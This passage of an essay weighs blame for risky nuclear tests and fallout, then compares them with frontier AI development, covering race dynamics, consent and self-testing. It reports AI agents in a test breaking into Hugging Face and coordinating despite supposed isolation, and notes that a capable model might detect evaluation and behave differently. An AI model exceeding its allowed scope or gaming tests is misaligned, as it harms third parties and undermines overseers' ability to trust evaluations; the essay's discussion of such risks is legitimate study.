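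Michelle Moody-Adams objected in 1994 to excusing people for wrongs that their culture accepted. She argued that people who profit from a practice often don't want to know what is wrong with it, and that a whole privileged group can share that reluctance. Harman goes further in *When Is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (Harman, 2017), where she holds that moral ignorance never excuses. In *Does moral ignorance excuse?*, Levy is more inclined to excuse people in the past. If they were not really ignorant, he argues, we must explain how they could act so badly, and the plausible explanations imply that they are not to blame or that we are in no position to blame them.

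According to the committee's interviews with doctors of the period, American researchers had apparently heard of the Nuremberg Code but did not think it relevant to their own work, and they gave healthy volunteers fuller information than sick patients. Unlike the slaveholder, they had met the argument for consent, from judges of their own country, and already applied something like it to healthy people, but they failed to see that it also covered the sick. Rosen might still excuse a doctor who sincerely believed that patients were different, but he could less easily excuse the officials who wrote the AEC's consent rule and then let it lapse, because they knew what they should have done.

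### Moral luck

Blame also seems to depend on how things turn out. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed this in a pair of papers in 1976, and Williams called it moral luck. Nagel compares two equally careless drivers, one of whom hits a child who runs into the road while the other gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver far more, though the only difference between them was outside their control. Nagel saw no easy solution. If we ignore everything a person did not control, we also have to ignore his character and the situations he faced, such as whether he ever had to decide about injecting a patient with plutonium. Little then remains to judge.

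Michael Zimmerman replied that the unlucky driver is responsible for more things, including a death, but is no more to blame than the lucky one. He later argued, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), that whether an act is right depends on the evidence and not on what happens. He uses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor can give a patient drug A, which will partly cure a minor illness. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

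This seems right for a doctor who has looked up everything she could. It is less clear how to judge someone who has little evidence because he chose not to look for it. The AEC decided against testing milk, partly to avoid alarming people, and its officials then had little evidence that milk was dangerous. Zimmerman's view can handle such a case if the decision not to test is also judged on the evidence available when it was made, which by 1953 included radioactive iodine in the thyroids of sheep.

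### Experiments on hindsight

Psychologists have measured how far knowing the outcome distorts such judgements. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of four other groups a different outcome. On average, the group told nothing gave a British victory a chance of about 34 percent, and the group told that the British had won gave it about 57 percent. Being told a false outcome had a similar effect. In a second experiment, people who knew the outcome tried to answer as if they did not, but still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

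Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) tested whether a decision's result affects how people judge its quality. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with heart pain has a bypass operation that kills 8 percent of patients but would relieve his pain and give him about five more years of life. Students were given all the information the physician had, learned either that the man survived or that he died, and rated the physician's decision. Across five studies of medical choices and money gambles, people rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The participants whom Baron and Hershey asked said that the result should not count.

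Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) found that people's judgements depend largely on whether they see cases alone or side by side. When each participant read about only one person, a bad outcome made the act seem more wrong, mainly because it made the harm seem more probable beforehand. When the same participant compared a lucky person with an unlucky one who had behaved identically, the great majority blamed them equally, though participants still tended to punish the unlucky one more. Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń (2023) confirmed the effect on perceived probability in ten experiments with 2,043 people and found that some methods reduced it.

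Some of what looks like bias may be reasonable, because people expect more care around dangerous things. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reviews an experiment in which participants judged a truck driver who hit a nail he could not have foreseen and injured a cyclist. They held him more liable if he was carrying dangerous chemicals. People also disagree about how much care is enough. American courts have sometimes, but not always, ruled that it was negligent to omit a precaution that would have prevented an accident but was not common practice.

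### Trinity and Bravo side by side

Kneer and Machery's results suggest comparing a lucky gamble with an unlucky one. Before the Trinity test, physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but it didn't. They predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 5 megatons, and it yielded 15.

| | Trinity: igniting the air | Bravo: yield and fallout |
|---|---|---|
| What was known | The bomb had far too little energy, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses | The design was new, and the last wind forecasts had got worse |
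| What people could have checked | A separate group could have reworked the calculation | Laboratory work on lithium-7, and moving the islanders out first |
| Who gained | The American war effort and the scientists' own project | The American weapons programme |
| Who was asked | Nobody outside a small circle | Nobody on the atolls downwind |
| What happened | The air did not ignite | Bravo overexposed about 665 islanders and all 23 of the fishing boat's crew |

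One overlooked reaction tripled Bravo's yield, but the margin against igniting the air was far too wide for a single such oversight to overcome. The physicists could have known this before Trinity, because Bethe had made his argument about the repulsion between nuclei three years earlier.

The main reason to blame the people who ran Bravo is that they gambled on the weather, not that the yield was larger than they expected. If the bomb had yielded the expected 5 megatons and the wind had carried a third as much fallout to Rongelap, the islanders would have received very roughly 0.7 gray instead of 2. That is still about 17 times the task force's own limit of 3.9 roentgens. The estimate is crude, because a smaller cloud would have met different winds, but it shows that the islanders were in danger even if the physicists were right about the yield. The commanders could simply have moved them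 to another atoll beforehand, as the Navy had done temporarily in 1946 for the Crossroads tests, whose bombs were more than 200 times smaller than the one expected at Bravo.

If the wind had turned north that morning, the decision to fire would have been just as bad, but probably few people outside the task force would ever have heard of it. The outcome still matters because it revealed faults that an uneventful test would have hidden, such as the untrained men at the radiation monitors. It also created obligations. A commander owes the islanders an explanation even if he is lucky, and decades of medical care as well if he is not. This fits Zimmerman's idea that bad luck adds to what a person must answer for.

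The good outcome at Trinity does not excuse the lack of outside review, but the decision to go ahead was well founded for reasons that do not depend on the outcome. Fallout was the more serious gamble, and it is more comparable to Bravo. Scientists had warned of it, but nobody told the people living downwind, and Warren privately called the result a narrow escape. The men responsible for Trinity's fallout acted much like those responsible for Bravo's, but their bomb was smaller and the wind was more favorable.

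### People who are never harmed

Most people whom the tests put at risk never fell ill because of them, and the feared ignition of the atmosphere never happened. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. She reasoned that people have an interest in avoiding danger, so exposure to it leaves them worse off even if they live to a healthy old age. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, disagrees because a person who stays well seems to have lost nothing.

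The fear that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere is a difficult case for Finkelstein's view that risk is itself a harm. If the laws of physics never allowed the air to burn, the chance reflected only people's incomplete knowledge of those laws. It is odd to say that Compton's doubts made a farmer in India worse off in July 1945. But the farmer might still complain that a few strangers had decided for him.

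John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk can wrong people by taking away safe choices. If someone hides traps in a field, the people who cross it have lost safe paths, even if they never step on a trap. Similarly, a mother in St George, Utah, who gave her children fresh milk in 1953 thought she was choosing something safe, but the nuclear tests had taken that choice away without her knowledge. Taken strictly, the argument would condemn almost everything, because every car removes some safe ways to cross a road. Oberdiek answers that people may impose a risk if they can justify it to each person who bears it, which officials who hide the risk have not tried to do.

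The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) held that individual informed consent did not apply to secret releases such as the Green Run, accepting that nobody can ask a whole county for permission one person at a time. But there are other ways to involve people, such as public notice and a chance to object, which American environmental law now generally requires. An early ACHRE draft noted that the people who proposed the releases often weighed the danger and debated what, if anything, to tell the public, so they had already thought of the question that later critics raised.

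### Wartime necessity

Necessity can justify an act, making it right in the circumstances, or excuse it, meaning that it was wrong but the pressure reduces the blame. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer accepted necessity as a justification only in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and of an appalling kind. He thought Britain faced one in 1940, but denied that the war with Japan justified the atomic bombings.

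By that standard, Trinity came too late. Germany had surrendered, and Groves was pressing for a date that would give Truman the result before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. Bravo came seven months after the armistice in Korea. The fear of the Soviet Union was real, but it lasted forty years, and treating that whole period as an emergency would permit almost anything.

Officials at the time did not always think that war removed the need for consent. Ruth Faden, who chaired the committee, said that even during the Second World War the government's medical research committee required prisoners in experiments to be volunteers and to sign written forms. Daniel Guttman, its executive director, added that the Pentagon adopted its consent policy during the Korean War. Two other members mentioned a less creditable decision by American authorities, made at about the same time as the prisoners'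 forms, not to prosecute Japanese researchers into chemical and biological warfare. Buchanan told the meeting that national security cannot override some obligations to human beings. Someone who rejects that can still ask what each wrong contributed to security. Unlike secrecy about the bomb's design, keeping the Ratliffs' dose from them in November 1945 protected only the people who had exposed them.

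Pressure is a better excuse for mistakes made in haste than for mistakes made when there was time to check. A physicist who had a few weeks to recheck a calculation in 1945 should be judged less harshly than the officials who declared Rongelap safe in 1957, three years after the Bravo test, without properly allowing for radioactivity in local food.

### Only survivors can judge

Trinity differs from every other case here because a bad outcome would have left nobody to hold an inquiry. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) worked out what this does to the historical record, in a paper that calls the effect the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a type of catastrophe strikes with probability P, and intelligent life survives it with probability Q. The share of surviving worlds that find such a catastrophe in their past is then

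PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, P, is one half and the probability of surviving it, Q, is one tenth. Out of 100 planets, 50 suffer the catastrophe and five of those survive, so 55 planets have historians and only five of the 55 have a catastrophe to record. Historians who took the frequency across their records as the true risk would put it at about 9 percent instead of 50. As Q falls to zero, so does the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe on record, however likely the catastrophe was.

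On this view, we can learn nothing about the danger from the 500 or so atmospheric explosions that did not ignite the air, because we could not have observed anything else. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the record is not biased in this way. One reason to agree with him is that evidence normally supports whichever theory made it more likely, and our being alive in 2026 is more likely if bombs can't ignite the air. The dispute matters less for Trinity than it may seem, because confidence that bombs can't ignite the air rests mainly on the energy calculation and on nitrogen measurements at Oak Ridge, neither of which uses our survival as evidence.

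The effect on moral judgement is harder to remove. Baron and Hershey's students judged the physician more favourably when the patient lived. When a gamble risks everyone's life, anyone left to judge it is like the students who were told the patient lived, and nobody can compare that judgement with one made after the gamble failed.

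## What the comparison with AI supports and where it fails

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have warned that it might one day kill everyone, and they are still developing it. The fear is that an AI system far more capable than people would pursue goals that nobody chose, and that nobody could stop it. Several writers have compared these companies with the physicists who worried that the Trinity test might ignite the atmosphere.

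### Who draws the comparison

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver does, because far more lives are at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people who would bear it.

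Trinity is the one precedent Häggström gives for risking everything on the planet. He notes that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended LA-602 by calling for further work. OpenAI's staff similarly wrote in 2023 that "further research is needed" about GPT-4, which they thought was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and OpenAI released the model.

The wording is similar, but Häggström is wrong to say that the Trinity test went ahead despite the doubts in LA-602, because that report dates from after the test. Those doubts also hardly applied to a bomb as small as Trinity, which had an enormous margin against igniting the air. OpenAI had no comparable margin, only the results of tests on the model.

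Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the comparison in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. He wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" but tested the bomb anyway, and he feared that governments competing over AI would take similar risks. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed the letter, which asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the comments on 28 July under the same title.

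The physics does not support Zhao's example. The worry was about nitrogen, not oxygen, and according to Bethe, the theorists had ruled out ignition three years before the test. The history of fallout has better examples of Zhao's point about competition. The commanders at Bravo fired even though the final wind forecasts had worsened, and they had not evacuated the islanders first.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to do a calculation like the one before Trinity. PC Gamer reported that he and three students had called for companies to be required to calculate whether an advanced AI might escape human control. Tegmark calls the probability of losing control the "Compton constant". The name is unfortunate, because Compton's three-in-a-million figure did not come from the physicists' calculation, which compared energies and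 gave no probability.

Ord treats the bomb more cautiously, as one of several cases that might help people developing AI. He said in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war and that AI was not a weapon, so he hoped there would be no arms race.

### Whether the race is real

By July 2026, people inside AI companies were describing a race. Leo Gao of OpenAI called it "deadly" and compared the point when AI systems begin to build better ones to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

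In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield argues that Americans have twice sped up the development of dangerous weapons to win races that did not exist. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Hitler decided against a large programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred intercontinental missiles. In 1961 they estimated that it had four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield fears that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China, and advises them to find out whether a rival is really racing before they join a race.

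Ord also accepts that Germany never came close to a bomb, but he thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew. He concedes that signs of the American work slightly sped up the German programme. He adds that some American scientists might have stopped if they had known that Germany had given up. But he is less confident than Belfield that information about a rival slows a race, because more news about Germany before 1942 would probably have sped up the American work.

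American AI companies are clearly competing, because each can see the others' products. But one government has authority over all of them, which makes this race easier to stop than one between enemies at war. Zhao thought that coordination between American companies could be straightforward and that competition with China was the greater threat. Belfield's question is most useful when applied to that competition with China. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, estimate that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed for advanced AI. If so, an agreement between the two governments would cover most of that supply.

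### What the developers say, and why they continue

The table lists some of the developers' statements. The 2023 statements come from Häggström, and the July 2026 statements come from Fortune and from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The September statements come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and a 2026 report by the news agency ANI.

| Date | Who | Statement |
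|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Altman | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| 2023 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | The risk is 10 to 25 percent |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI |
| July 2026 | Altman | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" |
| 28 July 2026 | Over 1,200 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta | Asked the government to help build the means of slowing down |
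| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | The industry must slow down together; Anthropic will admit outside evaluators. Altman agreed and promised to match this |

OpenAI began to release Astra two days after classing it as Critical, though it restricted access to the most dangerous abilities.

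Häggström suggests four reasons why the companies carry on. Their leaders think someone else will build the technology if they don't, and each company thinks it would be the safest one to get there first. They are confident they can solve the problems in time, and they make money from it. He finds the second reason in the companies' histories, because the founders of OpenAI distrusted Google's DeepMind and the founders of Anthropic distrusted OpenAI.

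The signatories of the July letter gave a similar explanation, describing "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and reports that OpenAI endorsed it and said that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. While the companies were asking the government to organise a slowdown, the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate one among themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September.

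Competition explains why no AI company wants to stop first, but it is a weaker excuse for the companies than it was for the physicists, because the companies can negotiate with one another and nobody could have negotiated with Germany in 1942. However, Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the letter, pointed out that antitrust law makes such negotiation harder.

Ord also describes what Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If any of several groups can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, even if most of the groups think the step unwise. In March 1939 Szilard, Teller and Fermi met to discuss whether to publish work on the chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two did not, and he agreed to follow the majority. AI companies have no such arrangement, so a cautious company may, by holding back, only let a less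 cautious one take the lead.

### Everyone at risk, including the developers

The AEC put its test site where few people lived, and the officials who chose it did not live downwind. An AI catastrophe would kill the developers too. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, wrote in his comment on the letter that the technology could easily do "as much damage to its creators as to anyone else". Downwinders and Marshall Islanders could complain that others had picked them to bear a risk, but nobody could say that of a catastrophe that killed everyone. AI developers also have a personal reason to be careful that the AEC's commissioners lacked.

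AI developers share the danger they impose on others, which makes AI more like worldwide fallout and the feared ignition of the atmosphere than the fallout in Nevada. But sharing the danger does not entitle them to impose it, just as being in the car does not entitle a taxi driver to jump a bridge with a passenger. Developers also differ from everyone else because they will become rich if things go well, and they can decide to stop. Ord's objection that a handful of scientists should arguably not have decided for humanity also applies to a handful of companies.

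### Published warnings

Officials in the 1950s kept their doubts about fallout secret, whereas AI developers publish alarming statements about their own products. This openness is an improvement because it lets outsiders check the developers' reasoning and lets legislators act on it, which Utah could not do without the AEC's data.

A warning is most useful to someone who can act on it, as a dairy farmer in Utah could have acted on a warning about fallout. Nobody can take a similar precaution against an AI system that has escaped human control, so most people are closer to the position of a soldier ordered to take part in a nuclear test.

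People also do not learn about particular incidents from general warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the decision to run the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Altman said he had never felt a security breach so "viscerally", Axios reported, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

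The victim knew about the attack before the company responsible did, just as the people of Rongelap saw the powder before the commanders understood the message from Rongerik. But the public had detailed reports on the cause within about six weeks, whereas Americans waited until 1997 for an official estimate of the iodine doses they had received in the 1950s.

Disclosure was slower in Australia, where the government learned only after a delay that a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, had been accessed in June 2026. A hearing took up the incident in October. A government cannot warn people who might be affected by such an incident until it knows about it.

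### Companies that test their own products

AI companies have a conflict of interest like the AEC's when they test their own models for dangerous abilities and then decide whether to release them. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against what the companies say in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The September promises to admit outside evaluators go further than anything the AEC offered, but a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

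Häggström doubts that the tests would be reliable even if outsiders ran them. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and people often discover new abilities months after a release. A sufficiently capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If he is right, a test that finds no dangerous ability shows only the minimum a model can do, as the off-scale monitor on Rongerik showed only the minimum level of radiation.

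### Consent from everyone

Häggström does not think that medical informed consent can apply to AI. If every person on earth had a veto, no large project could go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that without a veto it is misleading to speak of informed consent at all, because individuals cannot opt out. ACHRE had reached a similar conclusion about secret releases of radiation.

Häggström wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he notes that no such election has taken place. A 2025 open letter asked for a looser form of consent. It called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it was safe. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, commenting on the July letter,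 wrote that OpenAI also wants democratic processes to set the pace, and that voters cannot decide anything without information that the AI companies now hold.

A vote in the United States would still leave out most of the people at risk, as American elections left out the Marshall Islanders. An international body for AI would need its own access to the companies' systems, or it would depend on those companies as much as the UN Trusteeship Council depended on the American government.

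### Calculated risks and disputed guesses

The physicists in 1945 could compare the energy needed to ignite the air with the energy a bomb could supply. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is roughly 33,000 to 83,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, though Amodei was estimating the danger of the whole undertaking and not of one release. Häggström also puts the risk well into double figures. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2 percent chance of extinction, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. He reasons that other dangers already threaten humanity and that AI might help with them. These figures are judgements, and people with the same evidence reach very different ones.

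Sceptics can fairly say that a guess of 10 percent is no evidence that the danger exists. But without a calculation, developers cannot show, as the Los Alamos physicists could, that even very pessimistic assumptions leave a huge margin of safety. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. That seems right for a risk to everyone, though nobody could meet the demand if it meant proving a system harmless in every situation.

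Ord points out that people mean two different things by a "conservative" assumption. In 1939 Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume one would happen and take precautions. Ord saw the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where the conservative assumption was slow progress for AI researchers and fast progress for safety specialists. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were conservative in Szilard's sense, since they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure.

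### One test and many releases

Häggström warns that a tolerable risk may not stay tolerable when companies keep taking it. Suppose each new model had a 2 percent chance of destroying humanity. The chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98 to the power n, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Several companies release models every year, so reaching 35 would not take long.

The calculation assumes that each release is an independent risk. The risk of igniting the atmosphere did not accumulate in this way over the 500 or so atmospheric tests, because the laws of physics either allowed the air to burn or did not, and the answer was the same for similar bombs. If the only uncertainty is whether a certain kind of AI is dangerous, releasing ten models of that kind may add little to the risk of releasing the first. But companies keep making their models more capable, so reassurance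 about one model may not hold for the next, as Bethe recognised in the case of improved bombs.

Repetition also gives developers chances to learn from small failures. The atmosphere could not have ignited on a small scale as a warning, but AI agents can break into one company without causing a global catastrophe, and OpenAI paused some of its work after they did. This advantage is limited when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because the company cannot recall it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from such a model.

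### Benefits that people want

The people of St George benefited little more from the Nevada tests than other Americans did, and the Marshall Islanders benefited less. AI products, by contrast, have users who choose them. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release. Häggström accepts that the good a new model might do is enormous compared with saving five minutes in a taxi. If AI led to cures for common diseases, people who had never used it would benefit too.

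The difference most favourable to the developers is that many of the people they put at risk also benefit from AI. This makes it harder to call AI development a sacrifice of some people for others, as the tests often were. But a person who uses a chatbot to write letters has not agreed to a chance of extinction, and people who never use one face the same chance. Many of the benefits could also come from systems less powerful than those the companies fear most, just as underground tests could have replaced many of those in the atmosphere. Nobody knows yet how much people would lose by waiting to build the more powerful systems.

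### Companies that can be sued

Downwinders lost in court mainly because nobody can sue the American government over its policy choices. AI companies have no such immunity, so a victim who can show carelessness and harm can sue them. The prospect of paying damages gives these companies a reason to be careful that the AEC did not have.

However, lawsuits work best for harms like the Hugging Face attack, where investigators can trace what happened. If many companies' models each made fraud or illness slightly more common, a victim might be unable to show which one was to blame, and would face the same difficulty as a cancer patient in Utah. Courts also cannot make a company pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

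If AI companies came to do most of their riskiest work for the government, Congress could also give them immunity, as it did the nuclear test contractors in 1984.

### When nobody is left to compensate

Every remedy for the harm from nuclear testing came afterwards, and most came decades late. Presumptive compensation might suit some AI harms, but neither it nor apologies, inquiries or court judgements could remedy extinction. For a risk of that kind, all the protection has to come from checks made before the decision.

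Officials who harmed downwinders could suppose that a later government would make amends, as Congress partly did in 1990. Someone who risks human extinction cannot rely on that, so the case for outside review and some form of public agreement is stronger than it was for the Nevada tests. But this argument holds only if the risk of extinction is real, however small.

### The sceptics' case

Häggström's argument rests on three claims: that machines could become vastly better than people at whatever it takes to seize power, that this could happen fairly soon, and that such machines might have goals that conflict with ours unless someone finds a way to prevent it. He admits that the second claim is open to reasonable debate. Anyone who doubts any of the three has no reason to accept his comparison with a gamble on everyone's life.

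Forecasters have disagreed for years about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reported that professional "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, were more optimistic than AI experts. The experts know the technology better, but they may have entered the field because they already thought it momentous. The companies' warnings are not neutral evidence either, because calling a product dangerous also advertises its power. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the July letter while opposing "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

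Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. AI has not caused mass deaths, it has many peaceful uses, and no clear threshold, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade, separates those from the harmful ones. They conclude that governments should focus on how people use AI rather than try to lock the technology down. Even some who signed the July letter had doubts about slowing down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, and Dawn Song of Meta warned that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good.

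Sceptics can also point to Trinity, where the feared catastrophe turned out to be impossible, as Bethe had said from the start. But the example is less reassuring because experts have sometimes been wrong about what could not happen. Ord recalls that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Szilard said that reading about this remark led him to think of the chain reaction within about a day.

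Neither story settles whether AI could kill everyone. But much of what officials did wrong in Nevada has nothing to do with extinction. They hid what they knew, let the agency running the tests judge whether they were safe, and gave the people exposed to fallout no way to object. A sceptic who thinks AI will never do worse than break into other people's computers still has reason to want independent audits and prompt warnings for the people affected.
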